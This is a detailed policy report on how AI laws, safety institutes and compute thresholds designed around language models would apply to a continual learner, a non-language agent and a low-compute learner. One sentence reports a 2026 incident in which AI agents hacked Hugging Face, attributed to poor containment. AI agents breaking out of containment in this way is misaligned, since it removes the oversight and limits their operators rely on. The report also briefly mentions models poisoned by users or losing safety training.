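# What AI safety institutions built for language models would be worth after a change of architecture

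## What was built for language models, and what would a change of architecture alter?

AI safety institutions are the public bodies, laws, agreements and standards that exist to find and limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Most date from 2023 or later, and their designers had large language models in mind, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some researchers expect the most dangerous AI to work differently. If they are right, there will be an architectural shift, meaning a change in how developers build and train leading AI systems that is large enough that today's language models stop being the main source of risk. Some of what governments have built would then carry over with little or no change, and the rest would need rebuilding. Which parts carry over depends on details such as a number in a statute, the input format of a test, or when an agreement lets a government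 examine a model.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, the developer runs the network over text, mostly from the internet, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the network gives higher probabilities to the tokens that came next. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) reports that leading models used around 15 trillion tokens by early 2025. The usual score is cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Loss falls along a fairly smooth curve as computing power and data grow, so a developer can roughly forecast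 how good a model will be before paying to train it.

Post-training comes next. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that this stage has become much more expensive since late 2024. The developer then tests the model for dangerous abilities, adds safeguards and releases it. After release, the parameters normally stay fixed until the developer ships a new version. Users can change the model's output by giving it documents or connecting it to tools, but the network is still the one that the testers saw.

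Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is a total, like kilometres driven, whereas a chip's speed is a rate in FLOP per second. A common approximation for pretraining is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

because each token costs about two operations per parameter to process and about four more to work out the adjustments. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

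Caputo explains why regulators found training compute attractive. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, which governments can track. Few companies can afford such runs, so rules that apply only above a high compute threshold exempt everyone else. And if scale predicts capability, a regulator has some idea of what future models will be able to do. All three advantages rest on the assumption that more capability requires a bigger training run.

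### What governments and standards bodies built

Six kinds of asset matter to this question. In the table, a "trigger" is the condition that determines whether a law or agreement covers a system or developer.

| Asset | Example | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety institutes | The UK and the US announce government bodies to test advanced AI | November 2023 |
| Legal triggers | EU duties begin for general-purpose AI models, with extra duties presumed above 10^25 FLOP | August 2025 |
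| Access arrangements | The US institute signs agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before and after release | August 2024 |
| Audit standards | ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001, which prescribes how an organisation manages its AI work | December 2023 |
| Incident schemes | California's duty on large developers to report critical safety incidents takes effect | January 2026 |
| Trained staff | The UK announces the Foundation Model Taskforce, the team that grew into its institute | April 2023 |

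The institutes are the most visible of these. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) described the British, American and Japanese bodies as technical government institutions with a clear safety mandate and no regulatory powers. Their work centred on safety evaluations, which involve running a model through tasks to see what it can do in areas such as cyberattack or biological misuse. In October 2024 the UK institute had about £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and around a dozen staff. Both have since changed their names. The EU's AI Office, which opened in early 2024, does similar technical work but is also a regulator.

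Goemans and colleagues use the term model-level governance for measures based on what a particular model can do, such as testing it for dangerous capabilities or securing its weights. Some items in the table are not model-level. A management standard prescribes how an organisation runs its processes but not what properties its products must have, and a trained official can in principle study a new kind of system. But the evaluations, access agreements and compute thresholds all depend on there being a finished model that someone can identify and examine before its public release.

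### Why researchers discuss a shift at all

Language models are still improving. As of December 2026, they work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward. A year earlier, the median expert surveyed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040.

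The doubters mostly grant such results and say that something else is missing. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and founded AMI Labs, thinks the missing part is an understanding of the physical world. According to a Chinese news report of his talk in Seoul (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026), he said that language models excel at programming and mathematics because those involve predictable sequences, and that most real-world information is far harder to predict. His evidence is that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a fully self-driving car. He proposes a "world model", a system that predicts what the world will be like after a given action and can therefore plan by comparing actions. Brown University (2026) reported that he would train such systems on images, video, audio and scientific data, and that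 AMI Labs had raised over $1 billion.

According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, LeCun and Randall Balestriero claimed in a study published on October 29 that a small model with good training data represents the world better than a language model 660 times larger. That would be a real result about efficiency, but such a model would still fall well short of a general agent, which also has to choose goals, plan and act.

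Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Patel in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, that language models learn what people would say in a situation. They don't find out what happens when they act, so in ordinary use they get no signal that they were wrong. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 conversation with Sutton and Khurram Javed about their new company Oak Lab, explains why developers can't just let models keep learning during use. Updating a whole network on a single new example damages much of what it already knew, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Sutton thinks this can be fixed by giving every weight its own learning speed, so that most weights barely move, and by continually adding new random units for the network to try out. He also scoffs at the idea that a system with frozen weights could have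 PhD-level expertise, and at least in mathematics he has since been proved wrong. This doesn't affect his main point, because he had already told Patel that proving theorems is more like computation, while the consequences of acting in the world have to be learned.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of hypothetical brain-like AI, goes furthest. Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that the human cortex proves there is a powerful, fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet found. He guesses that training a human-level system with it would take something like one consumer gaming chip, a thousand times less compute than developers were using for language models in 2022, and that tens of thousands of actors could then do it. One objection is that someone would have found such an algorithm by now. Byrnes answered that the Riemann hypothesis had carried a large bounty for years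 and was still open because it was hard. The idea it needed did stay hidden for over a century and a half, but a language model then helped to find it. Byrnes expects language models to be no more than useful tools in the search for the next paradigm.

On the other side, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he expected, to within a year or two. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes him saying that continual learning may be "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicting a satisfying solution in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, sided instead with those who see a serious bottleneck.

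The main disagreement is over whether later systems can be built from language models. Patel told Sutton that nearly everyone expects future systems to learn mostly from experience, and asked why a language model couldn't be the starting point. Sutton replied that, historically, researchers who begin with human knowledge get locked into it and lose to those who don't. Javed gives a more technical reason. The new algorithms learn how to learn while they learn everything else, so he thinks a developer would have to use them to train a new model from scratch. If Javed is right, the systems that follow language models will be developed separately, perhaps by a different company, rather than built from existing models as Patel suggested.

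Surveys are inconclusive. TechSpot reported that 76% of 475 researchers in an early 2025 poll thought it unlikely or very unlikely that adding compute and data to current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human breadth of ability. The question covered only scaling, and developers have since changed much besides scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in 2026 the median AGI forecast was 2050, from the same panel that had forecast 2040 for the Millennium problems.

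In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that the big laboratories have no reason to risk a switch yet, because language models still improve with scale. But he also estimates how soon a successor might come, using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which things that have lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. If a paradigm has lasted *T* years, the chance that it lasts at least *t* more is *T*/(*T* + *t*). The transformer, the network design behind language models, appeared nine years ago. That gives an even chance of something equally revolutionary within nine years and, since 9/(9 + 3) is three quarters, a 25% chance within three. Deep learning is sixteen years old, so an equally large advance has a 25% chance of arriving within about five years. These forecasts are crude, since each rests on one data point, but a one-in-four chance within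 a few years is enough to justify asking what the institutions would be worth afterwards.

People who expect a shift also differ on whether to fear it. LeCun has "zero concerns" about recent incidents such as the July 2026 hack by OpenAI's agents of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he blamed badly designed containment. Byrnes, by contrast, hopes that the people looking for his algorithm fail.

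### Three systems to test the institutions on

"A different architecture" is too vague to compare with the requirements of a law or a test. Three hypothetical systems make it concrete, each without one feature that today's institutions assume AI systems have.

The continual learner is a language-based system that keeps changing its own parameters after release. Today a released model stays fixed, so a tester who examines it in March learns something about the model that people use in June. With a continual learner, the March result would describe an earlier version of the system. Goemans and colleagues list two ways such a system could drift into unsafe behaviour: malicious users might feed it poisoned data, or it might accidentally unlearn its safety training. The continual learner is the least exotic of the three systems. Javed notes that the coding tool Cursor already updates one of its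 models from batches of user data, and if Amodei and Douglas are right, the full version will arrive as an ordinary improvement to language models.

The non-language agent is a general agent trained on video and physical control. It produces actions but no text, images or video. It has no readable interface, so nobody can ask it a question, read its reasoning or check whether it refuses a dangerous request. It resembles the design LeCun describes in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, with intuitive physics learned from video, a persistent memory and planning towards an objective. He says such systems would be safe by design, but outside testers would need new tools to check that claim. Most robots that use frontier AI today are different because their controllers are language models or closely related models. But money and people are moving towards AI for the physical world.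 AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) opens with Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who felt in his eighth year of studying language models that he was hitting a dead end.

The low-compute learner is a very capable system that learns from little data, and a small company trains it with about 10^24 FLOP. Training no longer requires large scale, so developers are no longer limited to a short list of known companies. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips, standard AI processors of the mid-2020s, could do the training in about a month at typical efficiency. The total is a tenth of the EU's 10^25 threshold and a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in the American executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. It is also a cautious assumption compared with what the believers expect. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, took roughly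 2 × 10^25 FLOP by outside estimates, so Byrnes's thousandfold reduction would bring the total to about 2 × 10^22. Sutton and Javed want a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts, which Javed calls impossible with current hardware but plausible in five to ten years.

A real successor might combine all three changes. Byrnes's brain-like AI would need little compute and would also learn to control an unfamiliar robot within hours, just by practising. Considering the changes separately makes it clear which missing feature caused the failure when an institution fails on one of the systems.

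### Four questions for every asset

The same four questions apply to an institute, a statute, an agreement or a standard.

1. Whom or what does it name? A duty can attach to a "model", to a company above a certain revenue, or to a capability, and these have very different chances of covering a newcomer.
2. What does it measure? FLOP, answers to exam questions and the number of people harmed are all measurements, and only the last makes no assumption about how the system works.
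3. At what moment does it act? Some assets act during training, some just before release, and some only after an accident.
4. Who must know what for it to work? A compute threshold needs a developer who counts operations and tells the authorities. An evaluation needs staff who can get the system to show what it can do.

Car inspection illustrates these questions. EU rules require every passenger car to be inspected within four years of registration and at least every two years after that. For decades, inspectors also tested the exhaust, measuring carbon monoxide from petrol engines or smoke from diesels. Then manufacturers began to sell battery-electric cars in large numbers. The rules cover motor vehicles with at least four wheels, whatever powers them, so they already applied to the new cars, and the timetable carried over too. The exhaust test did not, since electric cars have no exhaust,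 and it could not detect a failing battery or fine particles from worn brakes. The inspectors' knowledge carried over in part. Brakes and steering are much the same, but high-voltage systems require new training, and only the car's own software can report the battery's condition.

Nissan began selling its electric Leaf in December 2010. In 2024 the EU adopted its Euro 7 regulation, which limits particles from brakes and wear from tyres and sets minimum standards for battery durability. The gap is weak evidence of how fast legislators could have moved, because electric cars were rare for most of those years and there was little urgency. The cars were also on the EU's registers throughout, whereas no one could guarantee a similar record of the low-compute learner.

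## Would the legal definitions cover a system that is not a language model?

EU inspection rules applied to electric cars without amendment because they define a vehicle by its wheels, regardless of its engine. AI laws also begin with definitions, and if a system falls outside the definition, the rest of the law doesn't apply to it, however dangerous it is. Lawmakers in the EU and the United States have adopted definitions that rely to very different degrees on assumptions about the technology.

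### The two definitions in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets different duties for "AI systems" and "general-purpose AI models". Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some level of autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". It infers from its input what to produce, which might be a prediction, a piece of content, a recommendation or a decision, and what it produces can affect the physical world or a virtual one.

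All three test systems fit the definition. The clause on adaptiveness comes close to describing the continual learner, and the word "may" means that frozen systems are also covered. The non-language agent fits because its movements are decisions that influence a physical environment. The low-compute learner fits because nothing in the definition depends on training compute. Ludvigsen (2025), in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, quotes the definition in full and calls it future-proof and, "quite surprisingly", technology-neutral.

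That breadth is worth less than it seems, because the heaviest duties on AI systems depend on what people use them for. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left both definitions unchanged. In Article 3 it rewrote only the definition of "safety component" and added two categories of smaller company. But it moved machinery to a list of products that are largely exempt from the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2, 2028. A factory robot run by the non-language agent would therefore still be an AI system, but most of the duties covering it would come from machinery law.

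Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. It excludes models used only for research or prototyping before market release. The definition also mentions training on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale", meaning that the model learns by predicting parts of its own training data, as language models do in pretraining. But the clause about training begins with "including where", so it gives an example rather than a condition. If it were a condition, the definition would not cover the low-compute learner, which learns from little data.

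The non-language agent is a harder case, but it probably qualifies. An agent that can drive, cook and repair machines performs distinct tasks on any ordinary reading, and manufacturers could build it into many kinds of robot. A developer who wanted to stay outside the definition would cite Recital 99, one of the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret an EU law. It gives large generative models as a "typical example" because they flexibly generate content such as text, audio, images or video, and that list doesn't include movement. But the word "typical" leaves room for other examples.

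The definition of a general-purpose AI model also determines whether the strictest duties can apply. The Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, but it can't designate a system that isn't a general-purpose AI model.

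### How the Commission decides in practice

"Significant generality" is hard for a company to check, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use an indicative criterion instead. A model should count as general-purpose if its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or audio, or can turn text into images or video.

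The compute figure is roughly what developers typically use to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data, about 17 trillion tokens by the approximation compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens. The Commission justifies the other half of the definition by arguing that models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives them such a wide range of abilities. This is a fair description of AI in 2025, but LeCun and others who expect an architectural shift dispute the argument.

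The low-compute learner, trained with 10^24 FLOP, exceeds the compute threshold by a factor of ten, so it qualifies if it writes or speaks. The Commission's only example of a model in scope is a text model trained with the same amount of compute. Byrnes's estimate for brain-like AI, about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, would fall below the threshold.

The non-language agent fails the criterion regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Two of the Commission's nine examples of out-of-scope models resemble it. One plays chess or video games, and the other models weather patterns or physical systems. Both fail the criterion because they can't produce language or make pictures from text, and the Commission adds that if they can do nothing else, their narrowness confirms that they are out of scope. Six of the other examples meet the criterion but do only one job, such as transcribing speech. The ninth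 is a limited text model trained with 10^22 FLOP. None of the nine is a general model that fails the criterion.

Under the guidelines, a model that misses the criterion but "exceptionally" displays significant generality is still a general-purpose AI model. The non-language agent would have to qualify through this exception, for which the Commission gives no worked example. The Commission doesn't always apply the criterion's wording strictly. It treats a model that sharpens images as meeting the criterion, although such a model makes images from other images, not from text. This leniency wouldn't help the agent, which makes no images.

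The guidelines do not bind courts. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the criterion as "not an absolute rule". But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and since August 2026 that enforcement has included fines. More importantly, developers classify their own models first. A company with a new kind of robot controller could read the criterion, conclude in good faith that it had no general-purpose AI model, and send nothing to the AI Office. Officials would then have to find the model themselves. Because the technical part is in guidelines, the Commission can revise it without new legislation, and it has already raised the possibility of using benchmark scores.

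The continual learner raises a different question, whether it stays the same model as it changes. The guidelines handle this well. The European Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of its "large pre-training run", including changes after release, as part of one lifecycle. An overnight update therefore doesn't produce a new, undocumented model. The provider has to keep the documentation current and, if the model poses systemic risk, assess that risk continuously.

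The legal definitions leave two gaps. First, if a customer's copy learns on the customer's own servers, the customer may be the one modifying it. In the Commission's view, the customer becomes a provider only when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and ordinary daily learning might never come near that. Second, if the new algorithms learn continuously from scratch, as Javed expects, there would be no separate pre-training run to mark the start of the lifecycle.

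### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier model" in three steps. An "artificial intelligence model" is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. This is nearly the same as the EU's definition of an AI system. A "foundation model" is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations.

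The first two layers apply well to a non-language agent. Video and physical control make a broad data set, and a small data set can still be broad, so a system that learns from little data can qualify. A general agent would probably also meet "generality of output" because it can produce a huge variety of movements, though its developer could argue otherwise, since every output is a movement. Some of the later duties still assume a language model. For example, a developer must publish a list of the languages that its frontier model supports, and this agent's list would be empty.

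The last layer excludes the low-compute learner, which falls short of the compute threshold by a factor of a hundred. A small company would also escape the duties that apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The legislature anticipated this possibility, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

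The word "version" is hard to apply to the continual learner. A developer must publish a new transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an old one. A system that changes a little every hour has no obvious versions, and the statute leaves large developers to set out in their own safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial.

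California planned for its definitions to become outdated. Each year, starting by January 1, 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". "Foundation model" isn't on that list, although the department could presumably raise it. The legislature would have to act on any recommendation. An earlier draft of the bill was more flexible, because it covered models below the compute threshold and let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer. Legislators had dropped both provisions, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed.

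The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act combined the compute threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced this with California's definitions, almost word for word, so the two states will have the same gaps when the amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York's new oversight office can recommend changes to any part of the law in its annual reports, which start only in 2028.

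### A definition that depends on a secret test

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order has no compute threshold and no list of outputs.

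Unlike the definition of "frontier model" that triggers duties in California and New York, this one could cover the low-compute learner. A small company's model would qualify if it were good enough at hacking, whatever it cost to train. The continual learner could also qualify, but it might cross the threshold months after the government had tested it and found it harmless.

The non-language agent would probably score close to zero on the benchmark, because hacking normally means reading code and typing commands, and this agent does neither. The benchmark is classified, so outsiders can't check whether it has some other way of testing a model. The order covers only cyber capability, so even a perfect test would not flag an agent for being able to run a weapons workshop. The order also rules out mandatory licensing. Developers choose whether to ask for an assessment and whether to give the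 government early access, so they can ignore the scheme without breaking any rule.

The table sets out the results. "Probably" marks cases where the wording is open and a court or regulator would have to decide.

| Definition | Legal force | Continual learner | Non-language agent | Low-compute learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU "AI system", Article 3(1) | Binding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU "general-purpose AI model", Article 3(63) | Binding | Yes | Probably | Yes |
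| Commission's indicative criterion | Guidance only | Yes | No, except through the "exceptional" clause | Yes, if it generates language |
| California and New York "foundation model" | Binding, but has little effect alone | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| California and New York "frontier model" | Binding (New York from January 2027) | If above 10^26 operations | Probably, if above 10^26 operations | No |
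| US "covered frontier model" | Directs agencies; voluntary for developers | If it passes the cyber threshold | Probably not | If it passes the cyber threshold |

The legal definitions fit the continual learner best, which is unsurprising because it is the system closest to today's models. The binding text of the AI Act fits the non-language agent better than the Commission's guidance on applying the Act does.

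### Where does a "model" end and a "system" begin?

Every definition in the table except Article 3(1) covers models, yet the AI Act never defines "AI model" on its own. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) studied how much agreement there is on what the term means. They searched three academic databases for papers since 2012 in which a term such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They screened 896 records, kept 37 studies, and also read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents by hand.

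The two searches produced 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. These counts include some duplicates, and the academic search covered only sources in English. Most of the official definitions derive from one by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which drew on a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

The meaning of "model" shifted. In the textbook, a model is an agent's picture of how the world works. It predicts what would happen, and another part of the agent chooses what to do. By 2024 the OECD was also using "model" for the core component that turns inputs into outputs, which suits a language model. It added that a model's parameters "usually remain fixed after deployment".

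Courts already have to distinguish between a language model and the app built around it. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app that ran on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. They had argued that the underlying model was responsible. The court blamed how they had built the app, including their standing instructions to the model and their safety settings.

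Sun and colleagues propose a clearer distinction between a model and a system. A model is its trained parameters plus the architecture needed to run them. A system is one or more models plus an interface to the outside world and whatever connects the parts. Under these definitions, the continual learner's changing parameters still belong to the model, because it doesn't matter when the training happened. But if a rival product stored the same lessons as notes in a database, only the system would have changed, so two products with the same new ability could be subject to different duties.

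A design like LeCun's is harder to classify, because its world model is a model in the old textbook sense but only one of several parts. Sun and colleagues treat trained parts as a single model when they produce an inference together and can't do so separately. A world model that makes useful predictions by itself might therefore count as a separate model, and its developer could argue that the generality belongs to the assembled system, not to any model inside it. If a court agreed, the agent would fall outside Article 3(63) for reasons unrelated to its risks. Sun and colleagues accept that some future system might have no distinct part that could be called the model. They limit their detailed definition to today's neural networks and expect the framework to work for at least five to ten years.

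### Should the law name the technology at all?

Sun and colleagues ended up with two pairs of definitions, a general pair meant to last and a precise pair that officials can apply now. Lawyers have argued for decades about this trade-off between durability and precision under the name of technology neutrality, the idea that a law should regulate what a product does, regardless of how it works.

Bert-Jaap Koops pointed out in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006) that "technology neutrality" covers several aims. Some people want the law to avoid favouring one technology over its competitors, while others want statutes that don't need rewriting after every invention. But wording abstract enough to outlast a technology can leave people unsure whether the law applies to them. One solution is to keep the statute general and put the technical detail in lower-level rules that officials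 can change quickly. The EU has done roughly this with Article 3(63) and the guidelines.

Paul Ohm, an American law professor, defended the opposite approach in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010). New technology can make surveillance much more powerful, and a neutral law extends old permissions to the new methods without anyone deciding that this is wise. A law that names its technology goes out of date, which forces legislators to reconsider it. California's finding about additional legislation is somewhat similar. But Ohm's argument works only if somebody brings the outdated law back to the legislature. A developer no longer covered by a safety duty has no reason to complain, and under a law based on reporting, officials may not know that the developer exists.

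Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, doubts that careful drafting can solve the problem, since nobody can foresee every technology. Her *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) distinguishes four legal problems that technical change can cause: a new technology may need its own rules, it may be unclear how old rules apply to it, old rules may cover too much or too little, or they may become obsolete. These problems need different remedies. A paragraph of new guidance could largely settle the non-language agent's uncertain position under the AI Act, but the low-compute learner's position under California law is already clear, and only the legislature can change it.

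Neutral wording in a statute doesn't stop assumptions about technology from returning when others fill in the detail. Marco Almada's *Regulation by Design and the Governance of Technological Futures* (2023) argues that when EU law tells developers to build legal requirements into their software, it hands part of the rule-making to software designers. General definitions pass on decisions in a similar way. The EU's legislators wrote "significant generality", and Commission officials turned it into a test about language and pictures. The July 2026 amendment also creates a list of codes, some of which refer to the underlying technology, for the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems, and lets the Commission amend the list.

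### What happened when gene technology changed

Regulators of genetically modified crops had to deal with a real change of method, and the American and European definitions fared very differently.

In 1987 the US Department of Agriculture began to regulate engineered organisms under its powers against plant pests. In practice, its rules covered an engineered plant if the plant itself, the source of the new DNA, or the carrier used to insert it was a plant pest. This included most early crops, because developers usually inserted genes with *Agrobacterium*, a bacterium that causes tumours in plants. Developers later learned to insert genes without it, and in 2011 the department confirmed that its rules didn't cover a herbicide-tolerant Kentucky bluegrass from the lawn-care company Scotts. The company had used a gene gun, which fires DNA-coated metal particles into cells, and no DNA from plant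 pests. In 2016 the department reached the same conclusion about a mushroom that Yinong Yang of Penn State had edited with CRISPR to brown more slowly.

The department adopted a replacement in 2020, nine years after the bluegrass decision. The new rule based regulation mainly on a plant's new trait and how that trait worked, and exempted some changes that conventional breeding could also produce. In December 2024 a federal court in California struck the rule down, which restored the plant-pest trigger.

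The EU's 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms covers any organism, apart from humans, whose genetic material has been altered in a way that doesn't occur naturally by mating or natural recombination. It exempts mutagenesis, which at the time mostly meant using radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations. Gene editing also causes mutations, but at chosen places. French farmers' groups went to court over whether the exemption applied to such newer techniques, and in July 2018, in case C-528/16, the Court of Justice ruled that it covered only techniques with a long safety record. Gene-edited crops therefore stayed under a law written before CRISPR editing existed.

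Many plant scientists thought the result absurd, because a mutation made with radiation was exempt from the directive while the same mutation made with CRISPR required full authorisation. In 2021 the Commission concluded that the law no longer suited some of the new techniques, and in 2023 it proposed a replacement for plants. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal in December 2025. It would exempt plants from most of the rules if conventional breeding could also have produced them, and the other plants would remain fully covered.

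The plant-pest trigger resembles a compute threshold, or the Commission's requirement that a model generate language, because each depends on something developers happened to need at the time. The EU's directive resembles Article 3(63), with wording broad enough to still apply after a change of method. Broad wording also has a drawback, since the EU took more than seven years after the ruling to agree on how to exempt low-risk plants. The American gap is weak evidence that missing a product leads to disaster, because the best-known cases were a lawn grass and a mushroom. The developers of those products had also written to the department to ask whether the rules applied, whereas an AI company that concludes it falls outside the Commission's criterion has no need to contact anyone.

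The comparison also gives only limited support for covering a non-language agent. The Court kept gene editing inside the directive partly because a recital limited the exemption to techniques with a long safety record. The AI Act's recitals on general-purpose models describe large self-supervised models and generated content, so they would give judges less basis for covering an agent that only moves. A ruling also takes time, and the French court that referred its questions in October 2016 waited 21 months for the answer.

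## Would training-compute thresholds still work if far less compute were needed?

The low-compute learner would escape the strictest duties in the EU, California and New York because its developer used only 10^24 FLOP to train it. The EU's threshold is 10^25, and the two states use 10^26, as President Biden's Executive Order 14110 did before President Trump revoked it. All these thresholds are based on the assumption that dangerous AI will keep needing enormous amounts of computation.

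### Why regulators count operations

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute thresholds as a first filter. A developer whose training compute exceeds the threshold has to notify the authorities and test the model, and the safeguards required should then depend on the test results. American pollution rules are similar in that officials check a contaminant's concentration before they carry out a full study of the ecological risk.

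The filter assumes that more compute lowers a model's loss, that lower loss usually brings more capability, and that more capability usually brings more risk. Heim and Koessler concede that each of these correlations is weak, which makes compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They still prefer it to the alternatives because a developer can estimate the total before training starts, and a cloud company can check it without seeing how the model works. The threshold also spares small developers. At 2024 prices, Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a final training run costs about $70 million for 10^26 operations and $7 million for 10^25. At the same rate, renting chips to train the low-compute learner would cost about $700,000.

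Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game, since a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold gets a weaker model. That is true only while the algorithm stays the same. They accept that compute would become less useful if something replaced deep learning, but expected such a change to be gradual. A year later, Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Heim, sounded less confident. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a report for the European Commission's research centre, they write that algorithmic breakthroughs tend to come suddenly.

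### What counts towards the total

A developer can estimate training compute from the model, using the approximation 6 × parameters × tokens, or from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds of training × share of the peak achieved

For the low-compute learner, a thousand chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that peak for a month (2.6 million seconds), would perform about 10^24 operations. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulation because it works with any training technique. It would also work for the non-language agent, since a chip's operations can be counted the same way whether a network learns from text or video.

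New chips would be harder to deal with. The AI Act counts floating-point operations, and California counts "integer or floating-point operations". Heim and Koessler advised the EU to say just "operations", in case developers move to another kind of arithmetic. Even that wording might not cover the 20-watt mind that Sutton and Javed want, which would need hardware that doesn't exist yet. If that hardware computed with analogue currents, officials would have to decide what counts as an operation before they could apply a threshold.

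Legislators also had to choose which stages of training count toward the threshold. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts compute used for anything meant to improve the model "prior to deployment", including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually added around 1% more compute. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, including those made after release.

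This difference matters for the continual learner. Suppose it starts as a model with 100 billion parameters and 9 × 10^24 FLOP of training, just under the EU threshold, and then learns from 10 billion tokens of use a day. Each day adds 6 × 10^21 FLOP, so the total passes 10^25 after about five and a half months. Under the recital's wording, the compute added in those months may not count, although the Commission's guidelines treat changes after release as part of the same model's lifecycle. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers who train a model continuously should notify the Commission once they commit to a plan that will cross the threshold within a set time. This would be a modest change and wouldn't require a new metric.

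### A link that language models have already loosened

Compute was becoming a worse guide to capability even before language models had a successor. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the problem in 2025 with policy writers from Google DeepMind. Their main example is reasoning training, a form of post-training in which a model learns to work through problems at length. They compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably the same model with reasoning training added and more time to think. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1 scored 77%. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and using that much compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

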